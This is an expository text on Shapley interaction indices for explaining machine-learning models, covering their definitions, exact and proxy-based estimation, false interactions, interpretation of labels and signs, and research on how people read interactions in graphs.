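Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat an explanation as an approximation of the whole value function. For any set of features, adding up the main effects and interactions inside the set should come close to the set's value. Faith-Shap chooses the numbers that minimise

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − (sum of the explanation's values inside S) ]²

over all sets S. The match must be exact for the empty set and for the full set. For a set of size s out of d features, the weight μ(S) is proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. If the explanation has only main effects, these weights give the ordinary Shapley values.

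With three features, the six sets of size one or two all have the same weight and a value of 0 in the game. The explanation predicts a for a single feature and 2a + b for a pair, so the quantity to minimise is 3a² + 3(2a + b)². Matching the full set exactly requires b = 1/3 − a. Substituting gives 3a² + 3(a + 1/3)², which is smallest at a = −1/6, so b = 1/2.

With these values, the explanation predicts −1/6 for one feature and 1/6 for two, where the true value is 0 in both cases. Its squared errors add up to 1/6. Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0 for one feature but predicts 1/3 for two, so its squared errors add up to 1/3. A negative main effect in Faith-Shap is therefore like a regression coefficient in that it improves the overall fit but does not mean that the feature alone lowers the output.

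Tsai and colleagues prove that only one index both satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency and solves such a fitting problem. The four axioms alone do not determine a single index, since Shapley-Taylor also satisfies them. Tsai and colleagues consider the fitting requirement more natural than the recursive and interaction distribution axioms, though that is a matter of judgement.

Tsai and colleagues' main example has 11 people who may work on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A team of two or more produces 1 unit per person, minus p units for each pair of people. When p is 0.1, one would expect a main effect near 1 and a pairwise value near −0.1. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and +0.1, so the people appear to help each other. When p is 0.2, Shapley-Taylor gives zero for every main effect and pairwise value, although every team of two to ten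 people produces something.

The example suits Faith-Shap because the output of any team of two or more follows an exact formula of order two. The only exception is a person working alone, which is the case Shapley-Taylor uses for its main effects. The function with the term cx₁x₂x₃ suits Shapley-Taylor because each feature there has a clear effect by itself. Shapley-Taylor is better for finding what a feature would do alone, starting from the reference, while Faith-Shap is better for predicting the output when several features are missing.

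k-SII and Faith-Shap always agree at order two when there are only three features, but not in general. If the game requires four features instead of three, k-SII gives −1/4 and 1/3, Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10, and Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and 1/6.

k-SII and Faith-Shap share a weakness that appears in a majority vote, where the output is 1 when at least two of three features are present. The second-order difference for any two features is +1 when the third is absent, because both are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either is enough. These average to zero, so both indices give each pair 0 and each feature a main effect of 1/3, as if the features acted independently. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3, which fits the fact that no feature can decide the vote alone.

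### When the order is high enough

The three indices give different results only when a model has effects above the cut-off. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of terms with at most n features each, all three give the same explanation at order n, which consists of the model's own terms. Ordinary Shapley values therefore recover the curves of an additive model, which needs only order one, while a GA2M needs order two. The same GA2M can be divided into terms in many ways, as the discussion of purification showed, and the indices recover the terms that match the chosen value function.

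The result holds for interventional averages even when features correlate, but for observational averages it requires independent features. Although the rent model is additive, observational averages gave it an interaction of −75 when the flats' features were correlated.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested whether the result holds for approximate Shapley values. They trained an additive model on data about people's travel to work and explained it with the default version of Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. The estimates for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

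When the order is too low, different models can have identical explanations. At order two, k-SII and Faith-Shap give the three-feature game the same explanation as a model that actually subtracts 1/6 for each feature and adds 1/2 for each pair, even though the two models give different outputs when only one or two features are present.

A model can leave out interactions among three or more features. Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues (2026) did this for a rare immune disorder in *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, using records of 222 patients. Their model is a logistic regression with one coefficient for each symptom and one for each pair of symptoms. With 20 symptoms, it would have 210 coefficients. Adding triples would raise that to 1,350, too many to estimate reliably from a small group of patients. In their tests on eight public biomedical datasets, stopping at pairs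 gave the best balance of accuracy and resistance to noise.

Even in this model, the single-symptom coefficients are easy to misread. They are Shapley values, so each includes half of the symptom's interactions, but Alsaidi and colleagues describe them as independent contributions.

### Exact calculation and sampling

Bordt and von Luxburg's software package, nshap, calculates all three indices directly from the values of every set of features, which is practical only for small inputs. Witter, Parafita and colleagues note in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) that exact calculation for larger inputs is generally feasible only when the model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit, as linear models and decision trees do.

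Tree SHAP relies on each leaf of a tree depending on only a few features. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use this in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* to derive a formula for each leaf's contribution to any group's interaction. Adding these contributions over all the leaves of a tree gives the exact interaction for that tree, and adding over all the trees gives it for the ensemble. The time to compute one group's interaction grows in proportion to the size of the trees. Like GPUTreeShap, the algorithm can skip groups of features that never occur together on a path.

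For other models, programs estimate the indices from a sample of feature sets. SHAP-IQ uses every sampled value in the estimate for every group, which is fast but noisy, and the noise increases with the order. Thies and colleagues show that, for groups of two or more features, the bound on the variance grows as n^(s − 1) divided by the number of samples, where n is the number of features and s is the order. With 20 features, a triple needs roughly 20 times as many samples as a pair for the same bound. KernelSHAP-IQ fits a regression with a coefficient for every group. It is more accurate but needs enough samples to fit all the coefficients.

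Tsai and colleagues counted how many model evaluations it took to bring the mean squared error of the pairwise values below 0.001. They used a language model that rated 15-word film reviews and a boosted-tree model of bank marketing data with 17 features.

| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

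Faith-Shap was estimated with a regression that favours explanations with few nonzero values, and the other two indices were estimated by sampling random orders of the features. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the saving comes from the index and how much from the estimation method.

Sampling also affects the value function itself, because each value is an average over reference data. Bordt and von Luxburg studied this with checkerboard functions, whose output flips between 0 and 1 as any of k features crosses from one square to the next. Such a function has a single interaction, of order k. With too few reference samples, the estimates contained false lower-order effects. These disappeared for three features as the sample grew, but for seven features, even a million samples were not enough to measure the interaction precisely, though the estimates reliably showed that a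 high-order interaction existed.

### Proxy models for large inputs

A film review can have hundreds of words, and each evaluation of a large language model takes a lot of computation. Newer methods therefore train a faster model, called a proxy, to predict how the original model responds when some of its input is missing. They then calculate the proxy's interactions.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, apply this idea to language models and to a model that matches images with captions. Their method has three main steps:

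1. Hide random parts of the input, such as words, and record the model's output each time.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from which parts are visible.
3. Extract the interactions from the trees and keep only the largest.

For an input with n parts, the ProxySPEX paper used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n evaluations, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a review of 256 words. It measured accuracy as the share of variation in the output that the explanation reproduced when parts of the same input were hidden in 1,000 new ways. By this measure, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent better than a lasso with one coefficient per part. ProxySPEX kept improving with more evaluations after the lasso had stopped.

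An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 evaluations to find interactions of order five among 100 features, although there are 75 million groups of that size. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the evaluations. Total time fell less, by a factor of about three for a small language model and five for the image-caption model. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters.

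ProxySPEX explains the proxy, so any error in the proxy carries over to the explanation. ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, corrects for this by writing the original model's value function as the proxy's value function plus a residual. Because the indices are linear, the interactions of the two parts add up to those of the original. ProxySHAP calculates the proxy's interactions exactly from its trees and estimates the residual's from the samples it already has.

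The correction reduces bias but adds noise, and the noise increases with the number of features and the interaction order. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than n^(k − 1), where k is the highest order. They also tested it when explaining how an image-caption model compares pictures with text. The inputs had about 60 to 72 parts, and the correction took ten times as long and did not improve the result.

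The tests of ProxySHAP covered 54 datasets, usually with 30 predictions from each. The error measure was the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true interactions. ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large numbers of model evaluations, often by several orders of magnitude. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the models in the tabular tests were themselves boosted trees, which probably favoured a proxy of the same kind, but the advantage also held for neural networks. The experiments ran on *shapiq* (2024), a software package for calculating and estimating Shapley interactions.

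A proxy can be even more efficient if its structure matches the input. For molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau use a proxy with one component per atom and links along the chemical bonds. With as few as 50 evaluations, its Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones, where 1 means the two sets of scores are proportional. Sampling methods needed 10 to 100 times as many evaluations. The proxy assumes that distant atoms affect each other mainly through the atoms between them. A model with strong long-range interactions would need a larger proxy or a different structure.

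### Which orders trained models use

If trained models relied mostly on main effects and pairs, stopping at order two would lose little. To test this, Bordt and von Luxburg calculated the average order of the terms in four kinds of classifier on four small datasets, giving larger terms more weight. The averages varied widely. The additive models had no interactions by design, yet were nearly as accurate as the others. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar known cases, had very high average orders but tended to be less accurate than the additive models. Despite their high order, they are easy to explain by showing the similar cases.

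The results for language models are more encouraging for short explanations. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 interactions were enough to preserve the accuracy of their explanations in a sentiment task and an image-caption task. The important interactions were also hierarchical. When they removed one feature from one of the strongest interactions, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80 percent of the time. This would mean a search can start with small groups and add features to them.

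Part of this hierarchy may come from measuring interactions with Fourier coefficients, which capture how the output depends on whether an odd or even number of a group's features are present. The game that is worth 1 only when all three features are present has one nonzero Möbius coefficient, but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset. It would therefore count as perfectly hierarchical, although no single feature or pair has any effect by itself. The finding supports using boosted trees as proxies, but it does not show that a strong three-word interaction usually comes with strong effects of its separate words and pairs.

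Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, report that pairs of features interact strongly when very few or nearly all of the other features are present, and weakly when about half are. This U-shaped pattern appeared in networks for images, text, three-dimensional shapes and tabular data, and was already visible after ten passes through the training data. The paper calls the number of other features present the "order" of the interaction, though "context size" describes it better. To measure interaction strength, they took each pair's average second-order difference at each context size, then averaged its absolute value over pairs and inputs.

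Context size is related to interaction order but differs from it. The second-order difference for a pair in a given context is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of every group made up of the pair and any number of features from that context, including none. This sum is just the pair's own coefficient when no other features are present, and it includes interactions of every order when all of them are. A large difference in a large context could therefore come from a few triples or from one interaction among all the features.

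Deng and colleagues attribute the U shape to the number of possible contexts of each size. With 20 features, a pair has one context of size 0 and one of size 18, but 48,620 of size 9. They argue that the training signals from so many contexts point in different directions and largely cancel, which makes interactions in medium-sized contexts hard to learn.

The same cancellation could occur in Deng and colleagues' measurements, because they average over contexts before taking the absolute value. If the differences were independent random numbers around zero, the average over 48,620 contexts would be about 220 times smaller than a single difference, and the plot would be U-shaped even for a model that had learned nothing. The effect would be weaker in a real network, where similar contexts give similar differences, but the U shape alone does not show that networks fail to learn these interactions.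 The theoretical curve matched the measurements only after Deng and colleagues replaced the number of features with a much smaller effective number.

They also trained networks to rely more on particular context sizes. Networks that relied on small contexts performed better on new data and were harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Networks that relied on large contexts fitted the training data more closely and made better use of an image's overall structure.

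## What an interaction value does not tell the reader

An interaction index can correctly identify which features interact without showing the reader how they interact. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh tested whether the common measures find the right pairs and whether their values show how a feature acts in a given prediction.

### Finding the right pairs

Oh wrote eight functions of eight features. One was additive, and the other seven had known interactions, including a product of two features, an exclusive-or, a three-way product, and a product that applied only when another feature was above one half. Oh trained a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network on 3,000 noisy rows from each function, then explained 20 predictions from each model. Oh repeated everything with five random seeds.

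If a function has k interacting pairs, precision is the share of the k highest-ranked pairs that truly interact. The H-statistic is global, so it gives one ranking per model, while the other measures give one per prediction. The table shows averages over the seven functions with interactions. Its third row is Oh's own method, localized case-based feature importance (CBFI).

| Measure | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
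|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SHAP interaction values for trees | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Localized CBFI | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| H-statistic (global) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The H-statistic probably failed because of its denominator, as in the tests by Gao and Sun. The greater difficulty of global rankings does not explain the failure, because all the other measures ranked the true pairs first for every model when Oh averaged their scores over the predictions.

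Oh's method, localized CBFI, was slightly less precise than k-SII on all three fitted models, and Oh recommends the established indices for finding which pairs interact. The argument for using localized CBFI depends on what it adds once those pairs are known.

### One value, two mechanisms

In this example, two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are each equally likely to be high or low. An OR function outputs 1 if at least one is high, and an AND function outputs 1 only if both are. Oh compares an OR with both features high to an AND with x₁ high and x₂ low.

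| Known features | OR, both high | AND, only x₁ high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |

The interaction is −0.25 in both cases, but for different reasons. In the OR, each feature is enough by itself, so the other adds nothing. In the AND, x₁ has no effect because x₂ has not met its condition. Changing the output requires changing both features in the OR but only x₂ in the AND, and a reader cannot tell which is needed from the interaction value.

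### Labels for how a feature acts

Oh's method assigns each feature in a prediction one of six labels, based on three quantities:

- The standalone effect is how much the output changes when the feature takes its actual value and all the others take background values.
- The in-context effect is how much the output changes when the feature takes its actual value and the others already have theirs.
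- The effect of the remaining features is how much the output changes when they take their actual values and the feature itself keeps a background value.

A feature's interaction with everything else is its in-context effect minus its standalone effect. In the rent model, the central flat's balcony has a standalone effect of 50 and an in-context effect of 75, and the remaining feature, location, has an effect of 125. The balcony's interaction is therefore 75 − 50 = 25, as before.

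| Label | How the feature acts in this prediction |
|---|---|
| Inactive | It has no effect large enough to matter |
| Standalone | Its effect is about the same alone and in context |
| Amplified | The other features strengthen its effect |
| Redundant | Its effect shrinks or disappears because the others already supply it |
| Gated | Its effect shrinks or disappears and the others do not supply it |
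| Reversed | Its effect changes direction in context |

Only the effect of the remaining features can distinguish a redundant feature from a gated one. In both the OR and the AND example, x₁ has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0. The remaining feature raises the output by 0.25 in the OR and lowers it by 0.25 in the AND. Under Oh's rule, a weakened feature is redundant if the remaining features make up for at least half of the lost effect, so x₁ is redundant in the OR and gated in the AND.

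Two features in the same interaction can have different labels. In the AND example, the low value of x₂ reduces the output by 0.25 alone and by 0.5 in context, so the interaction of −0.25 amplifies x₂. The same interaction switches off x₁.

### Testing the labels

Oh tested the labels on functions whose logic makes the correct label clear. For example, if the output is 3x₁ when x₂ is above one half and 0 otherwise, x₁ is amplified when x₂ is high and gated when x₂ is low. Oh compared localized CBFI with rules that derive the same labels from Shapley interaction values. The table shows the share of correct labels for each true mechanism, pooled over the three types of fitted model.

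| Information used | Amplified | Gated | Redundant | Reversed | Standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII, sign and size only | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| k-SII with the effect of the remaining features | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| k-SII with the sign of the partner's effect | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Localized CBFI | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The zeros are less striking than they look. A rule based only on sign and size can't distinguish redundant from gated cases, as the OR and AND example shows, and random guessing would have got about half of these cases right.

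A little extra information solves most of the problem. Adding the combined effect of the remaining features raised the overall accuracy of k-SII from about 0.50 to between 0.88 and 0.91, slightly above localized CBFI. Using the partner's sign worked even better, but that rule requires knowing in advance which feature is the partner. With SHAP interaction values for trees, adding the combined effect of the remaining features helped less. Overall accuracy was about 0.80, and the rule detected only 40 percent of reversed cases.

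A reader can therefore get most of what they need to identify the mechanism from a full set of Shapley quantities, but not from a single interaction value. For a pair of features, an explanation could print all four values in the OR and AND table instead of only their combination.

### Equal SHAP values, different labels

In Oh's tests, 45 to 57 percent of pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels, depending on the dataset. The pairs came from four random forests trained on data about medical insurance, wine, California housing and bicycle rentals. Oh explained 60 predictions from each forest and counted each feature in each prediction as one entry. Even when both entries in a pair were for the same feature in different predictions, 36 percent of pairs had different labels.

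In two wine predictions, for instance, alcohol had similar SHAP values (0.170 and 0.175), but its effect was standalone in one (an interaction of 0.008) and amplified in the other (an interaction of 0.078).

For comparison with these percentages, two entries drawn at random from the pooled data would have different labels at least 55 percent of the time, since the most common label covered 47 percent of the entries. Equal SHAP values therefore seem to be little evidence of whether the features act in the same way. A classifier that Oh trained to predict the label from the SHAP value alone was right 37 percent of the time, worse than always guessing the most common label. Accuracy rose to 76 percent when the classifier also had the main and interaction parts. But only 812 of the 3,360 entries remained after the exclusions described earlier.

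The insurance model predicts annual medical charges in dollars. For smokers, smoking alone raised the predicted charge by about $18,800 on average. The interaction depended on body-mass index (BMI), adding about $7,200 for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and subtracting about $8,800 for those below 30. With the interaction included, smoking added roughly $26,000 for obese smokers and $10,000 for the others.

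A global summary hides this change of direction. The average absolute interaction between smoking and BMI was 3,464 dollars, by far the largest of any pair, but that figure does not show whose predicted costs the interaction raises and whose it lowers. As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and left everything else unchanged. The resulting changes in predicted cost correlated at 0.96 with the in-context effects. These amounts describe the fitted model and are not evidence of what smoking costs.

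### What the sign means

A negative interaction can occur without redundancy, although researchers often infer a mechanism from the sign. Heidari and Rabusseau write that a positive Shapley interaction indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy, and *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) gives the same interpretation for pairs of features. This interpretation fits the OR with both features high, but not the AND with only x₁ high, where the interaction is also negative but the features are not redundant.

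The rule can fail in the other direction too. Suppose both features of the AND are low. The output is 0.25 when neither is known and 0 once either is known, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0.25 = +0.25. Either low value alone makes the output 0, so the two features are redundant, yet the interaction is positive. A positive value means only that the output is higher than adding the separate effects would give. When those effects are negative, a positive interaction weakens them.

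The sign also depends on the reference. If a model contains the term c·xᵢxⱼ and the features are independent, averaging over the background gives

c·xᵢxⱼ − c·xᵢμⱼ − c·μᵢxⱼ + c·μᵢμⱼ = c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the background means. The interaction has the same sign as c if both features are above their means or both are below, and the opposite sign if one is above and the other below.

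An interaction value can be positive for one record and negative for another, even when the term in the model looks like one feature suppressing the other. One of Oh's test functions contains the term −5x₁x₂, and both features have a mean of 0.5. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.9, the interaction is −5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.8. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, it is +0.8. If the mean of x₂ in the background changed to 0.05, the second value would fall from +0.8 to −0.1, without any change in the model or the person's record.

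The sign of an interaction value can easily mislead, as Oh's own papers show. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) treated a negative value for the term −5x₁x₂ as confirmation that the method could detect suppression. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* warns that such a term need not give a negative value, and offers the labels as a description that does not depend on direction. But *Actionable CBFI* (Oh, 2026), which uses the method to suggest how people could change an unfavourable prediction, again equates positive values with amplification and negative values with suppression.

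The choice of formula can reverse the sign of an interaction value. *Beyond feature attribution* measures how much the actual prediction drops when features are replaced with background values, then subtracts the drops for each feature alone from the drop for both together. For the central flat with a balcony, the prediction drops by 200 when both features are replaced, by 150 when only location is, and by 75 when only the balcony is. The result is 200 − 150 − 75 = −25, whereas the usual formula gives +25. Under that paper's interpretation, location and balcony would suppress each other, even though the landlord charges extra for the combination.

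The term "redundancy" can also confuse readers because it can refer to the data instead of the model's logic. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues, 2021) divides each feature's importance relative to another into percentages for synergy, redundancy and independence, across a whole dataset. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) proposes a single scale on which two nearly identical features score +1 and a product of two features scores −1. Redundancy is positive on that scale, but it is usually read as negative in Shapley interactions.

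Oh's labels do not measure how much information features share. When one feature was a near-copy of another, the models relied mainly on one of the two, and in XGBoost models the copy was labeled inactive in 72 percent of predictions. An inactive feature can still be informative, since the copy contains almost the same information as the feature the model uses.

The sign of a feature's share of an interaction can also depend on how the interaction is divided. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) compares a patient without heart disease with one who had it, using a model trained on 303 patients. Cholesterol, maximum heart rate and a measure from an exercise test had a joint interaction of 0.0103. An equal split gives each feature +0.0034. The paper's method instead moves the features gradually from one patient's values to the other's and credits each with the growth in the interaction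 along the way, which gives cholesterol −0.0044.

Both splits add up to the same interaction, and the negative share depends on moving all three features together. This counts against the claim that the positive share is a sign error. Neither share shows whether raising cholesterol would raise or lower the predicted risk.

### Interactions that only the model has

The training method can create an interaction that the true relationship lacks. Suppose true rents are additive, 500 + 200C + 50B, and we fit a decision tree limited to three leaves. The tree splits first on location, which matters most, and then on balconies among central flats. It predicts 700 for central flats without a balcony, 750 for central flats with one, and 525 for all other flats. In the tree, a balcony therefore adds 50 in the centre and nothing elsewhere. This interaction is real in the model, but it exists only because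 the tree was limited to three leaves.

Larger models show smaller effects of the same kind, including the small false interactions Oh found in fitted models. For the additive function, the largest false k-SII value averaged about 4 percent of the output's standard deviation for random forests and XGBoost and 1 percent for neural networks. With every feature set included, k-SII gives zero interaction for any additive model, so these values came from interactions the models had learned.

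A model can learn interactions from noise. In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) trained neural networks on 1,500 rows with 25 features and a purely random outcome, and the networks still learned interactions. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or internal units during training, reduced them. If dropout switches off each feature with probability one half, a single feature stays on half the time, a pair a quarter of the time and a triple an eighth of the time, so dropout weakens high-order interactions most. It can also suppress real interactions. On New York bicycle rental data, where travel patterns do involve interactions, the best dropout rate was zero.

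A model can also represent main effects as interactions. Each internal unit of a neural network adds up several inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, so it combines their effects even when the true effects are separate. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, therefore added a small separate network for each feature to reduce how much the main network represented main effects. For tree ensembles, *Interaction Detection with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles* (2018) attributes false interactions to the lack of a penalty for including them.

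When features are correlated, a model can include a false interaction in place of a true one. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) calls these false interactions surrogate interactions. In one simulation with correlated features, the algorithms could rank surrogates of strong interactions above weaker true interactions when choosing which pairs to include. With a correlation of 0.5, two of the three algorithms missed two of the four true interactions.

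Size helps identify some of these false interactions. In Gao and Sun's simulations without true interactions, the false pairs that two separately trained models shared typically accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the spread in predictions. In a simulation with three true interactions, the true pairs typically accounted for 24 percent. But in XGBoost models, interactions between near-copies were about a seventh as strong as the true interaction, so a minimum size high enough to remove them would also remove many real ones. The copies were less of a problem in neural networks, where the test returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

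### Thresholds and untested labels

Oh's labels also depend on how large an effect the analyst considers relevant. The default threshold is 10 percent of the output's standard deviation, or about 14 in the rent model. At that threshold, 95 percent of the labels on fitted models matched those on the true functions. Agreement fell to between 60 and 70 percent with a threshold of 1 percent, and rose to 97 percent with a threshold of 20 percent. A higher threshold makes agreement easier because it treats more effects as inactive, but it also hides small effects that someone may care about. Oh recommends reporting the threshold with every explanation.

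A label describes how a feature interacts with all the other features combined, so a reader who learns that the effect of smoking is amplified still needs a pairwise index to find out that the interaction is with BMI. Reversed cases were rare in the tests, and the method detected only 80 percent of them in random forests at the default threshold.

Oh alone designed the method, the labels and the tests of them. The tests use simple functions that each have one clear mechanism, whereas real data come with no known correct labels to check against. Oh does report results that favour competing methods, and anyone can check the arithmetic of the OR and AND example. The accuracy figures for the labels are less certain until other researchers test the labels on their own functions.

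Some of the method's earlier conclusions have changed. *Beyond feature attribution* reported that smoking had almost no main effect in the insurance model and that alcohol affected wine quality only through interactions. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, both features have large standalone effects. Oh traces the smoking result to a rule that counted a standalone effect only if the feature alone could match the full model's accuracy. An insurer relying on the earlier explanation would have concluded that the model did not penalise smoking by itself, when smoking alone added thousands of dollars.

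Oh did not test the labels on users, but proposes a study of whether people who see them can anticipate a model's behaviour and answer what-if questions better than people who see only attribution scores. *Actionable CBFI* claims to reduce people's cognitive burden, but the 76.9 percent reduction it reports is in the number of features a person would have to change, which does not measure how well anyone understood the explanation.

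## How well people read interactions in graphs

An explanation that separates main effects from interactions helps only if people can read it. Psychologists have long studied how people read interactions, mostly with graphs of experimental results. The participants looked at data, not models.

### A short tutorial and 48 graphs

Hood, Graber and Brase (2020), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types*, gave undergraduates a tutorial page that defined main effects and interactions and explained two examples, one with only a main effect and one with a main effect and an interaction. The students then saw 48 graphs, each with a key above it that shortened the definitions. For each graph they chose one of four answers: main effects only, an interaction only, both, or neither, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

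Every graph showed an outcome y and two continuous features, x and z. The colour plot was a scatterplot of y against x, with colour showing z. The contour plot had x and z on its axes and used colour for y. The other two formats were three-dimensional scatterplots, one fixed and one that students could rotate.

Hood and colleagues report the coefficients of a logistic regression. The table below gives these as approximate percentages of correct answers for a typical student. When the colour plot showed only main effects, the log-odds of a correct answer were 0.37, which corresponds to about 59 percent correct. When it showed only an interaction, the log-odds were 1.19 lower, at −0.82, or about 31 percent correct. The share of correct answers across all students may differ somewhat.

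| Graph | Neither | Main effects only | Interaction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour plot | 63 | 59 | 31 | 33 |
| Contour plot | 68 | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| Fixed 3D plot | 68 | 33 | 35 | 27 |
| Rotatable 3D plot | 65 | 51 | 26 | 31 |

Students did little better than guessing when a graph contained an interaction, whatever the graph's format. Being able to rotate the three-dimensional plot helped them see main effects but not interactions.

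Even these figures may be too high. Hood and colleagues analysed 128 of the 179 students who took part. They left out 38 who finished in under five minutes, two who completed less than three quarters of the study, and 11 who scored at or below chance. Low scores can be a sign of carelessness, but some of those 11 may have tried and failed.

A page of instruction and a permanent key were therefore not enough for most of these students to recognise interactions. The study can't show whether the tutorial helped, because every student read it. The tutorial had no example of an interaction without a main effect, but this is unlikely to explain the low scores, since students did about as badly on graphs with both effects, which the tutorial did illustrate.

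Braithwaite and Goldstone (2013), in *Flexibility in data interpretation*, gave 127 undergraduates more help with a simpler task. Each graph or table showed only four averages, such as the ratings of two drinks by two age groups, with the numbers printed. In a tutorial, the students learned to work out the difference between the drinks in each age group and report an interaction if the two differences were at least 5 apart. They practised on four examples with feedback.

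Participants then judged correctly whether an interaction was present 69 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They took less than six seconds on average, so many may have judged by eye instead of doing the subtraction. Across all the tasks, they were faster with graphs than with tables but not significantly more accurate. Their scores were higher than those in Hood and colleagues' study, possibly because of the rule, the feedback or the simpler graphs.

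The students were also about 20 percentage points more likely, on average, to report an interaction when a graph contained a main effect, although main effects and interactions were unrelated in the test data. With tables, the difference was 19 points.

### Why interactions resist smaller steps

A reader of an additive model can learn each feature's effect separately and add the effects up, but has to consider interacting features together.

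Higher-order interactions require readers to make more comparisons. The effect of a balcony is the difference between two rents. A pairwise interaction is the difference between two such effects. If a balcony adds 150 in the centre and 50 outside it, the interaction is 100. If street noise matters too, the reader has to compare that gap of 100 on quiet streets with the gap on noisy ones. Each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of bars, so a graph of a five-way interaction needs 32 bars.

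In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) used this property of interactions to test how many variables people can consider together. According to *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland press release about the study, the participants were 30 academics. They saw bar graphs of an interaction next to an incomplete description, and had to complete the description to match the graphs.

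Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With four-way interactions, they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With five-way interactions, they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

That limit applies to what a person considers at once. A reader with pencil and paper could write down each difference and then compare them. An explanation that prints the differences would save this work, but the reader would still have to understand what is being compared in the final result.

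Halford also suggested that people who face too many variables may simplify the task by leaving some out. People reading a model explanation might simplify it by treating the features as additive, but the study did not test this.

Later work suggests that people take in much less when nobody tells them what to look for. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed adults recruited online a bar graph for 15 seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a child who got shorter with age. The bars that revealed it were close together in one version and further apart in the other. The table gives the percentage of people who missed it.

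| Improbable pattern | Bars close together | Bars further apart |
|---|---|---|
| A phone battery lasts longer on video calls than on audio calls | 32 | 58 |
| A burger with fries has fewer calories than the burger alone | 24 | 54 |
| A child shrinks (graph with three ages) | 13 | 46 |
| A child shrinks (graph with two ages) | 0 | 44 |

Boger and Franconeri recruited 30 people for each version of the first three graphs and 20 for each version of the last, which they added as an exploratory test. All the graphs had only four bars, except the one with three ages. The researchers argue that people may be able to process very few relationships at a time, perhaps only one.

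This is compatible with the findings of Halford and colleagues, whose participants knew that they had to describe an interaction. Someone who overlooks the shrinking child may understand it immediately once it is pointed out. Seeing the improbable patterns also required only simple comparisons between bars, whereas seeing an interaction requires at least two such comparisons and then a comparison of their results. People who miss one of the simple comparisons have little chance of noticing the interaction.

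There are other reasons not to treat four as a fixed limit. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that counting related variables leaves out other mental demands, such as information a person has to remember for later in the task. For someone reading a graph, this could include the legend and the units. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* notes that researchers still disagree about what limits working memory. Candidates include the number of objects, their features and the relations among them.

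### Bars and lines

Suppose a graph shows the four rents, with location on the horizontal axis and the balcony in the legend. A bar graph has one cluster of bars for each location, and readers tend to compare the bars within a cluster. They see that a balcony adds 150 in the centre and 50 outside it. In a line graph, one line joins the two rents for flats with a balcony and another joins the two for flats without, so readers see that moving to the centre adds 300 with a balcony and 200 without.

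Both graphs show the same four numbers and the same difference of 100. But a tenant can see more directly from the bars whether to pay for a balcony, and from the lines which location to choose.

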